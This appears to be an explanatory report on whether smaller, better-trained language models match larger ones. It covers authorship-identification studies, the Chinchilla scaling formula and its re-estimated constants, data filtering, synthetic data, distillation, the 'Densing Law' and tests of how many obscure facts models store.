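Testing on unpublished text rules out only the first explanation. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested five post-trained models on 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had been made public. One of the researchers, who had helped run the conference, carried out this part alone with ethics approval and reported only totals. The models had no list of candidates, so the chance rate was close to zero, but Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time.

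Its success depended heavily on its familiarity with the reviewer. The researchers separately had it rate its familiarity with each name from 0 to 3. It identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. For fiction, Claude Opus 5.5 likewise named the writer for 92% of recent stories by people it reported knowing well, but for none of the 91 stories by people it did not know. A test that requires naming the author therefore measures familiarity with that author as much as skill at reading clues.

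Besides being familiar with an author, a model has to connect a new text with what it has learned about them. When Fable 5.2 reasoned for longer about Reddit comments, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% on accounts it was slightly familiar with, but stayed at about 89% on accounts it was very familiar with.

A text's topic also explains some of the successes. For 34 recent research papers, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors 12% of the time from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. The full text adds technical detail and references as well as style. In another test, the researchers had a model reword texts to hide the author's style. This lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments from 17% to 10%, so wording mattered but was not the only clue.

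These results provide little evidence about the effect of size. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only one of the five models whose size is public, has 552 billion parameters in its main network but named only 5% of the conference reviewers, so being very large is clearly not sufficient.

Post-training complicates the comparison further, because a post-trained model may decline to answer. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when run through Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when run through Anthropic's API. A tester should count refusals separately from wrong answers, or use a base model and read its probabilities.

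### Recognizing style without knowing the author

A model does not need prior knowledge of the candidate authors if the prompt includes a sample of each candidate's writing. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on standard collections of texts with known authors. A model first rewrote every text in a neutral style. The researchers then gave a base model one candidate's sample in both versions, followed by the neutral version of the test text, and measured the probability it assigned to the test text's original wording. They attributed the text to the candidate whose sample raised this probability most.

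If the model had memorized the test text, it would assign it a high probability whichever sample came first, so memorization should mostly cancel out. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The number of candidates varies between collections, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Model | Fiction, 2012 | Fan fiction, 2018 | Fan fiction, 2019 | Company emails, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
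| Gemma, 1 billion | 33 | 46 | 70 | 24 |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 61 | 63 | 84 | 24 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 44 | 52 | 72 | 23 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 71 | 70 | 89 | 21 |

Larger models did much better on all three fiction collections but no better on the emails. The researchers blame the email result on errors in that collection. They also tested whether models could tell if two texts had the same author. Between 1 and 24 billion parameters, the score rose by about 11 points on fan fiction but only about 6 on Reddit posts with matched topics. Part of the larger models' advantage may therefore come from recognizing topics, though the two kinds of text differ in other ways and the largest model came from a different family.

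Hicke and Mimno found a similar result with novels in *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025). Larger models were better at naming the author of a short passage, but the gains shrank as the models grew. On novels withheld from the training examples, the two best models were about 6.5 times as accurate as random guessing. They did better on passages from novels they had trained on, so some of the clues they used were specific to a book rather than its author.

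### A test with consenting authors

*Truesight* proposes a benchmark that would combine several of these controls, but its author had not built it. In a smaller version, a tester could recruit 100 people who have published little and ask each to write 800 words on the same everyday topic, such as a journey that went wrong. Participants would also report a few facts about themselves, such as first language, age group and type of work. The tester should tell them that a model might also guess things they haven't disclosed, and should let them withdraw. The tester would run open-weight base models on a private computer, never ask for names and publish only totals.

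After each text, the prompt continues with a sentence such as "The writer's first language is", and the tester compares the probabilities of a fixed set of answers, again subtracting each answer's log-probability without the text. Several checks make the scores easier to interpret:

- **Equal groups.** With the same number of people for each first language, a model gains nothing by always answering "English".
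- **Masked clues.** The tester removes places, employers and direct statements about the writer, then scores the texts again.
- **Several lengths.** Scores at 50, 200 and 800 words show how quickly each model moves away from the stereotype.
- **A separate group of well-known authors.** With their permission, the tester can measure how often each model recognizes their new, unpublished writing. If a larger model leads only on this group, its advantage is probably familiarity.

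With 100 people, each model's score has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Adding more people would reduce that margin more than adding texts by the same people, just as adding passages helps more than adding questions about the same passage.

Writers leave clues to their first language unintentionally. These clues are weak and scattered, so the model has to combine many of them. In tests of irony or implied answers, the tester writes each hint, which may make it easier to notice than a hint in ordinary prose. A writer's first language is also a matter of fact, whereas readers can disagree about what a story implies.

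The disadvantage is that the test rewards knowledge as well as inference, and larger models generally store more rare facts. A small model that never learned what a hook turn is cannot use the term to place the author in Melbourne, however well it reasons. To separate the two, the tester can begin the prompt with a short list of facts, one relevant and the rest about other places. If the small model then matches the larger ones, it lacked only the fact. If it still fails, it probably can't make the inference.

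## When a smaller model scores higher because it was trained better

The smallest Qwen3 base model beat GPT-3 at recognizing implied answers, although GPT-3 has nearly 300 times as many parameters. Better training is one possible explanation. Developers now train small models on far more text than OpenAI used for GPT-3, and they filter, rewrite and order the text more carefully. The effect of the amount of text is the easiest of these to estimate because there is a formula for it.

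### A formula for size and data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their losses:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*L* is the loss at the end of training, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the results. Each of the three terms has its own meaning:

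- *E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor.
- *A*/*N*ᵃ, the size term, is the extra loss of a model that has too few parameters to represent every pattern in the text.
- *B*/*D*ᵇ, the data term, is the extra loss of a model that has trained on a limited amount of text.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters shrinks the size term by 21%, and doubling the text shrinks the data term by 18%.

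GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. A suitable modern comparison is a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, similar to the smallest Llama 3. The table shows the formula's results for both models, first with the original constants and then with a later set.

| Constants | Model | *E* | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
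| Original | GPT-3 | 1.690 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Original | 8 billion | 1.690 | 0.175 | 0.084 | 1.95 |
| Re-estimated | GPT-3 | 1.817 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.01 |
| Re-estimated | 8 billion | 1.817 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.02 |

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated the later constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart. The original constants fitted these results badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the original team's fitting program had stopped too early. The new estimates are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658.

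The small model's predicted loss is 0.05 lower than the larger model's with the original constants and 0.01 higher with the new ones. Even the 0.05 gap is slight, since it means the small model typically gives the true next token a probability only about 5% higher (14.2% instead of 13.5%, for example). The formula therefore predicts that the two models are nearly equal, but we can't use it to determine which is better.

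The formula also has to extrapolate a long way to make this comparison. The original models were trained on at most about 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of what the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula got worse at predicting the losses of larger training runs from smaller ones as the difference in compute between them grew.

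### Training beyond the compute-optimal point

Training a model takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. By that estimate, the 8-billion-parameter model needed 2.3 times as much computing as GPT-3, even though it is smaller.

OpenAI could have used GPT-3's computing budget to reach a lower loss by training a smaller model on more text. On a fixed budget, adding 1% more parameters means using about 1% less text. The first change shrinks the size term by *a*%, and the second raises the data term by *b*%. The loss is lowest where these effects cancel, when *a* times the size term equals *b* times the data term. GPT-3's data term is much larger than its size term with either set of constants, so adding text would have lowered the loss by more than removing parameters raised it.

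*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget when *a* and *b* are nearly equal. That ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than 2, and the 8-billion-parameter model on 1,875. The original constants imply a best ratio of about 70, which contradicts the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. The re-estimated constants imply about 20, which agrees with those methods and is a good reason to prefer them.

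Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They compared it with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. Training the two models took about the same amount of computing.

| Benchmark | Gopher, 280 billion | Chinchilla, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.0 | 67.6 |
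| BIG-Bench, average of 62 tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| WinoGrande | 70.1 | 74.9 |
| HellaSwag | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA | 81.8 | 81.8 |

This is the clearest demonstration that better training can make a smaller model score higher. Chinchilla and Gopher shared a design and nearly the same mixture of data, though Chinchilla also had a slightly better training algorithm. Gopher did better on only four of the 62 BIG-Bench tasks. One was detecting dark humor, and another involved "crash blossoms", headlines that are easy to misread. Both tasks test something close to subtle understanding, but with so many tasks, a few such reversals could easily happen by chance.

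Developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, that ratio only minimizes the loss for a given training budget. It doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterward. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about a twentieth as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3, so a company with many users can recover the extra cost of training.

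More text can help only up to a limit, because it doesn't change the size term. The table compares a small model trained on unlimited text with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Model | Original constants | Re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, unlimited text | 1.86 | 1.99 |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 1.82 | 1.89 |

The larger model wins with either set of constants. A model trained on unlimited text would need about 19 billion parameters to match it according to the original constants, and about 88 billion according to the new ones. In practice, extra text may stop helping sooner, since *LLMs as Noisy Channels* describes experiments in which models got worse when they trained for too long, an effect the formula doesn't allow for.

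If small models mainly miss rare patterns, as the experiments on rare tasks suggest, a gap of only 0.04 or 0.10 in average loss could be concentrated in a few kinds of text and be large there.

### Why losses on different text are not comparable

A model's loss depends on the text it is predicting as well as how good the model is. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on computer code and 1.03 on chat logs from a technical support channel. A developer who adds code to the training data will therefore see a lower training loss, even if the model is no better at English.

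The constants in the formula depend on the text too. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to models that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained on C4, a collection of filtered web pages. Its estimate of *E* works out at 1.87, and its constants give losses of 2.06 for a model with GPT-3's size and data and 2.07 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The two losses are again almost equal, but both are higher than before because the text is different.

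A tester comparing two real models should therefore ignore the training losses that developers publish and instead measure both models in bits per byte on the same new text.

### Filtered data

The formula is also useful when it fails, because the failure shows that something besides size and token count affected the result. Qwen3 1.7B, which slightly outscored OLMo-2 7B in the harder test by Yu and colleagues, trained on about 36 trillion tokens, against about 4 trillion for OLMo-2 7B. The formula still predicts a lower loss for OLMo-2, by 0.06 with the original constants and 0.09 with the new ones, so the extra text is not enough to explain the result. Better data is an obvious possible explanation, because the formula treats every token as equally useful.

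Most developers filter web pages before training. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes from scratch on 172 billion tokens, chosen either at random or by its filter. The filtered text significantly improved results on eight common benchmarks. The amount of text was the same, so its quality must have made the difference.

Filtering training data may help small models more than large ones. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. They trained models of several sizes on each version and on the unfiltered sample, for many passes over the text. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to catch up with those trained on four of the filtered versions. At 330 million or more, models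 trained on unfiltered text eventually beat those trained on any of the five.

The larger models could even learn from damaged text. Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, and these eventually improved the model with 330 million parameters. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model with spare capacity can learn that they are related, while the sentence is mostly noise to a small model.

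These were small models trained repeatedly on little text, which favors keeping all of it. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for all of Common Crawl, dropping a standard filter would start to help at around 10³⁰ training operations. That is more than 25,000 times the computing needed to train a 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens. For now, filtering makes sense at every size, but it may discard text that only a very large model could have learned from.

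Many filters for training data use a classifier, a small program that compares each page with a set of high-quality documents and keeps the closest matches. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that this filtering raises benchmark scores without necessarily improving the model's predictions on the high-quality documents. If those documents contain prose in which writers leave things unsaid, a small model could gain on benchmarks without getting better at reading such prose.

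### Rewritten and synthetic data

Developers also have language models write or rewrite training text. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens each, changing only the data. One dataset was RedPajama, a collection of lightly cleaned web text. The other two replaced 40% of RedPajama with synthetic text. The table gives the average accuracy on 14 benchmarks.

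| Training data | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| With NVIDIA's synthetic text | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| With DatologyAI's synthetic text | 60.8 | 63.7 |

A 3-billion-parameter model trained on DatologyAI's text scored 4.2 points higher than an 8-billion-parameter model trained on RedPajama. Going from 3 to 8 billion parameters added about 3 points, and the best synthetic text added about 7. DatologyAI sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in the result.

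*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) supports the general finding. Synthetic text raised scores by 4.7 to 5.2 points, while changing the random seed moved them by less than 0.5. The researchers checked this with 72 training runs at four model sizes, so luck doesn't explain the gain.

The gains are uneven, however. In DatologyAI's models with 1 billion parameters, synthetic text added 14.8 points on easy school science questions and 10.6 on a reading test for middle-school students, but only 4.3 on HellaSwag and 2.1 on WinoGrande. One of the company's methods turns web pages into questions and answers, which resemble some benchmarks more than others. WinoGrande is also hard for models this small, and they scored only a few points above chance with either kind of data.

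Synthetic text seems to help mostly by presenting existing information more clearly and in more varied forms, rather than by passing on the knowledge of the larger model that wrote it. DatologyAI found that simple summaries of web pages helped about as much as Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories that a larger model had written from scratch. Using a model with more than 3 billion parameters to do the rewriting brought little further benefit, and the 2026 study found the same above 1 billion for most kinds of rewriting.

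### Distillation, architecture and mid-training

Distillation transfers what a larger model has learned. In ordinary training, a model trained on "The kettle boiled, so she made tea" learns only that the next word was "tea". In distillation, it also learns the probabilities the larger model gave to possible next words, such as 60% for "tea", 20% for "coffee" and 1% for "soup". Goedecke suggests in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that this richer signal is one reason small models have become so good.

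Distillation does not always beat ordinary training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) mentions an earlier study in which distilled models did worse. The paper gives a formula for predicting a small model's loss from its size, the quality of the larger model it learns from and the amount of training text. Whether distillation is worthwhile depends on all three, and a tester usually doesn't know the last two.

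Changes in architecture probably explain less of the difference between small and large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a much lower one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. But GPT-3 was already a transformer. The paper also compares an older kind of transformer with a modern one, and the modern version's advantage was about the same at every scale, so it should help small and large models alike.

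Mid-training can raise some scores sharply with very little text. The final phase of training did this for the 72-billion-parameter Covenant model's MMLU score with only 1% more text. By the formula, that much extra text would shrink the data term by less than 0.4%, and the model's size did not change. The gain must therefore have come from the selected data or the falling learning rate, but comparing one model before and after the phase can't separate their effects.

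### Capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed a single number for how well a developer has trained a model of a given size:

capability density = size of the reference model needed to match the score ÷ actual size

If a model with 4 billion parameters scores the same as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 12 ÷ 4, or 3. By the researchers' estimates, MiniCPM-3-4B and Gemma-2-9B both reached a density of about 3 in 2024, while Llama 1 was below 0.1 in early 2023. At a density of 0.1, a model with 65 billion parameters scores the same as a reference model with 6.5 billion.

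To find the reference size, Xiao and colleagues first trained models of six sizes, from 5 to 828 million parameters. They measured each model's loss on correct answers to benchmark questions, including reasoning steps written by GPT-4o, and fitted a formula that predicts this loss from model size and the amount of training data. Models this small mostly guess at random on the benchmarks, so the researchers used larger existing models to fit a second curve that converts loss into a score. To get a model's density, they work backward from its score to a loss, then from that loss to the size of a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

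They applied this to 29 open-weight base models, using MMLU, BBH and three tests of mathematics and programming. The highest density available on each date doubled about every 95 days. In 2025 the researchers published a version in a journal that covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025. It gives a doubling time of about three and a half months, according to Tsinghua University's summary, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

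This "Densing Law" implies that density grows about elevenfold in a year, so a model with 9 billion parameters could match one with 100 billion from a year earlier. Xiao and colleagues cite MiniCPM-2.4B, which performed about as well as Mistral-7B four months after Mistral-7B's release, with about a third of the parameters. However, the law describes the best-trained model at each date, and many new models have a much lower density.

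Xiao and colleagues also compared several pruned or distilled models with the larger ones they came from, and found that only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. They suspect that developers had not trained the others for long enough after shrinking them.

### Objections to the Densing Law

Density can rise because a developer uses more computing to train a model. *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on LessWrong, raises the possibility that the whole trend comes from training small models with ever more computing. The loss formula shows how strong this effect could be. If an 8-billion-parameter model has trained on 15 trillion tokens, a reference model with the same design and data quality that has trained on only 1 trillion would need 23 billion parameters to reach the same loss, using the re-estimated constants. The small model therefore has a density of 2.9.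 With the original constants, its density is about 10.

Xiao and colleagues would partly agree, since they attribute most of the growth to more and better data. The reason for a high density hardly matters to someone who wants to run a model on a phone, but it matters a great deal to anyone who takes the law as proof that developers have found better ways to train.

Another objection in the post is that the largest reference model has fewer than 1 billion parameters, so estimating the density of a model with tens or hundreds of billions means extending the curve far beyond the reference models. Any error grows in the last step, which converts loss into size. If the exponent *a* were 0.34, a 20% reduction in the size term would make a model appear nearly twice as large.

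Saturation, when the best models all score close to a benchmark's ceiling, makes this worse. The researchers' second curve flattens near the ceiling, so a rise from 95% to 97% takes a larger drop in loss than a rise from 50% to 60%. On a test with 200 questions, a two-point difference at that level could easily be luck, yet it would add a lot to a model's density. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that older benchmarks and those with fewer questions are the most likely to be saturated. Four of the five benchmarks that Xiao and colleagues used date from 2021 or earlier.

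Contamination could also inflate the trend. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination makes progress on a benchmark look faster than progress in the skill itself. Xiao and colleagues left out post-trained models partly for this reason, but they acknowledge that many developers add instruction data during pretraining and that some models are over-optimized for benchmarks.

The choice of benchmarks may be the most serious problem for judging subtle understanding. Three of the five test mathematics or programming, and none tests irony, implied answers or stories. A different choice can change the result completely. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested obscure facts and found no significant growth in density over time. Nobody has calculated a doubling time for understanding unstated meaning.

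### The case for a small "cognitive core"

If small models keep improving at reasoning but not at storing facts, a developer could try to build a model that can reason but looks up the facts it needs. This "cognitive core" would be small, perhaps 1 to 3 billion parameters. Goedecke traces recent interest in the idea to Andrej Karpathy and Sam Altman.

Goedecke argues in favor, first because dense models waste computation. A dense model that sorts someone's email also runs the parameters that store the order of the kings of England. Searching for a fact when it comes up would take much less computation. Size also seems to improve a model less than one might expect. Goedecke's rule of thumb is that a well-made model half the size is about 90% as smart, though he gives no measurement for this.

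Goedecke doubts that separating reasoning from knowledge will work, because reasoning may depend on knowledge. People learn a method from concrete examples and only later apply it more widely. A model without the examples might never learn the method. He also cites research by Anthropic suggesting that larger models form more general concepts. A small model might represent only "dog" where a large one also represents "pet" and "animal". If good reasoning needs such concepts and they take up a lot of a model's capacity, a small core could not hold them.

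Subtle understanding is a hard case for the idea, because a model has to detect that something is missing before it can look it up. The unfamiliar phrase "hook turn" could prompt a small model to search and find that the writer probably lives in Melbourne. When a narrator who denies entering a house describes its wallpaper, there is no unfamiliar phrase to search for, but a small core might still infer that the narrator went inside, since that takes only everyday knowledge. Texts are difficult when an ordinary-looking phrase has a special meaning for a particular group of readers, because nothing prompts a model that has not learned that meaning to search for it.

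### What benchmarks may miss about size

Some evidence suggests that larger models have advantages that benchmark averages hide. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that small models quickly reach their limit while larger ones stay ahead on some benchmarks but not others. An average over many tests can make two models look equal even when one has a wide lead on a few of them, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro had over V4.1-Flash on short factual questions.

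The tests closest to subtle understanding give conflicting results. Newer small models outscored GPT-3 on implied answers, but in the false-belief test by Trott and colleagues, model size mattered more than the amount of training text. That test is weaker evidence than a comparison in which only size changes, because its models came from many developers whose training data varied widely in quality.

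A more direct test would compare a very large base model with a small one that predicts text equally well. The large one would be an older model trained on relatively little text for its size, such as Falcon 180B, and the small one would be a newer model trained on far more. The tester would try several small models until one matched the large model in bits per byte on recent fiction that neither had seen, then give both the paired texts with irony, jokes and unreliable narrators. If the large model still won clearly, it would have a real strength that its lower score on ordinary benchmarks doesn't reflect. If they tied, better training would probably have given the small model the same ability. The tester would need several such pairs, because models from different developers also differ in their training data.

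## Measuring how many facts a model has stored

Better training can teach a small model to add numbers it has never seen together, because one method works for every sum. But no method can work out the founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine, so a model that hasn't stored the year can get it right only by chance.

Storing such a fact takes a minimum number of bits. Picking one year out of 500 equally likely ones takes about nine yes-or-no questions, so the year carries about 9 bits of information (log₂ 500). General knowledge reduces this a little. If a model has learned that nearly all museums of a certain kind opened in the last 150 years, it needs about 7.2 bits for each opening year instead of 9. It still needs those bits for every museum, because knowing when a thousand museums opened hardly helps it predict when the next one did.

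### Bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much a model can store by training models based on GPT-2 on invented facts. The training text was short biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and sex. There were 263 possible employers, so each person's employer carried 8 bits of information. If a trained model gave the right employer a probability of 50%, 1 bit of uncertainty remained and the model had stored the other 7. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the stored bits for all the people, including their names, and divided the total by the number of parameters.

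Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, and none stored more than 2.3. When trained on each fact 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. After some extra training, the models could also answer questions about what they had stored, but this depends on the training text stating each fact in varied wording. In earlier work by the same researchers, models trained on only one fixed biography of each person could recite it but almost never answer questions about it.

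Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorization with random sequences of 64 tokens instead of facts. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits. Random tokens give no clues about one another, so a model can only predict them from memory. As the team added more sequences, the amount each model memorized rose and then leveled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Across sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. The true capacity could be higher, because a better training method might fit in more.

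The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues but had models memorize random labels, and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. The usual figures of 2 and 3.6 are therefore rough guides. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes.

| Parameters | At 1 bit each | At 2 bits each | At 3.6 bits each |
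|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 GB | 2 GB | 3.6 GB |
| 405 billion | 51 GB | 101 GB | 182 GB |

Leaving names aside, each invented person takes 47.6 bits, so the smaller model could store 336 million of them in its two gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters has room for all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Their estimate assumes that the 20.5 billion words in those sources contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which they believe but did not measure.

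Real models store fewer facts than these ceilings allow, because grammar and skills also take up room and because much of their training text is useless. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. With a special token in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, they stored half as much. Better data can therefore help a small model store more useful facts, up to its ceiling.

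### A test with seven tiers of obscurity

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests real models with 1,400 questions. It was first published in April 2026 and later revised, and its only author is Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. These are mostly easy, because a model can't write reliable questions about facts it doesn't know. Most of the harder questions come from Wikidata, a public database, and from records of computer scientists and their papers.

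Li used six models of increasing capability to sort the questions into seven tiers. A question belongs in the third tier, for example, if the third model can answer it and the second can't. None of the six could answer the questions in the seventh tier.

| Tier | Size at which models begin to answer | Example | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.5 billion | Capital of Norway | 7 |
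| 2 | 0.5 to 7 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14 |
| 3 | 7 to 32 billion | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 28 |
| 4 | 32 to 235 billion | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 30 |
| 5 | 235 billion to 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 22 |
| 6 | 1 to 10 trillion | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 8 |
| 7 | over 10 trillion | Country where Tadekho Hill lies | 2 |

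A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, after excluding some that refused too many questions or that post-training had damaged:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. The fitted line gives 39% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 66% for one with 405 billion. Size alone accounts for 91% of the variation between these models (R² = 0.910). Reasoning before answering added only 2.3 points on average and nothing in the seventh tier, as one would expect if nobody can work these facts out by reasoning.

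For the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active ones, with fits of 0.67 and 0.41. *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a replication of the first version by Sturb and LawrenceC, points out that part of this gap arises because most of the active counts lie between 10 and 40 billion, and a narrow range makes any fit look worse. When Li used the scores to estimate each model's size, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones, a much smaller difference than between the fits.

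A controlled experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li is better evidence. Their mixture-of-experts models used only 8.8% of their parameters on each token, but stored about three-quarters as much as dense models of the same total size. They would have stored about an eleventh as much if only active parameters stored facts. DeepSeek's V4-Flash is therefore much closer to a model of 284 billion parameters than to one of 13 billion in how many facts it can store.

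### Whether newer models know more for their size

If the Densing Law applied to obscure facts, a model would score as well on them as one twice its size released three and a half months earlier. Doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 points, so scores at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. Li tested this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so there may have been no improvement.

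Li repeated the calculation with the scores that developers had published on four other tests:

| Test | Models | Points gained per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

Scores rose quickly on the tests that need reasoning but hardly moved on the purely factual one. A new small model can therefore beat an older, larger one on GPQA and still have stored far fewer obscure facts.

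The trend stayed flat in every check in the replication, with the monthly change always within 0.4 points of zero. Sturb and LawrenceC allowed for differences between developers and model families, left out reasoning variants, and removed the models Li had used to sort the questions. But they reject Li's claim to have falsified the Densing Law, because Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover factual recall.

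The data are also consistent with slower progress. At the top of Li's interval, scores would rise by 4 points a year, enough for a model to match one almost twice its size from a year earlier. The Densing Law describes the best model at each date, whereas Li's line follows the average one, so a few developers could have become much better at fitting facts into a model of a given size without raising the average much.

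### Problems with the questions and the scoring

Li made the first version in about four days with AI coding agents, and nobody else reviewed it before publication. Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 questions, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong. Many were about a researcher who shares a name with others. They also found Li's program raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion to 1.5 trillion parameters.

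Li's revision removes 89 questions and no longer subtracts points for wrong answers. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. That range is too wide to determine the size of a closed model, but this matters less when comparing open base models of known size.

Refusals are a problem with post-trained models, because Li's scoring treats "I don't know" as ignorance. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, lower than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 72.6%, but it declined 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while 3.7 Sonnet declined only 15%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), another test of factual knowledge, therefore also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their rates of such errors were 81% and 64%. Base models have had no training in when to refuse, so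 their scores should be easier to interpret.

The way Li selected questions may also exaggerate the effect of size. Li dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller sorting model had answered them correctly and a larger one had not. Some of these questions were probably ambiguous, but others may have concerned facts that the larger model lacked. Removing those would make knowledge look more closely tied to size than it is.

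Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Predictable Confabulations* by not using models to select the questions. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and had software check nearly 9,000 references against online catalogs. The topics ranged from fewer than 50 publications to millions. Among 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, accuracy rose with model size and the number of publications on the topic, and a formula based on the two accounted for 60% of the variation in accuracy. The effect of the topic is hard to interpret, because the models chose which references to give and a broad topic offers more famous papers to choose from.

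### A small version for two base models

Four tiers of 100 questions would be enough to compare an old base model of 405 billion parameters with a new one of 8 billion. The tester can sort the questions by the number of views of each subject's Wikipedia page, which doesn't depend on what any model knows. For 78 of Li's questions, page views correlated at 0.77 with how often models answered correctly. The facts should be older than both models' training data, and each question should identify its subject fully, as in "the town of Putnam in Connecticut".

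The few-shot prompt contains five solved questions about other subjects of the same kind, followed by the new question. The tester should also try an unfinished sentence, such as "The founding year of Eliot, Maine, is", because a model may have stored a fact in a form that only one of the two prompts brings out.

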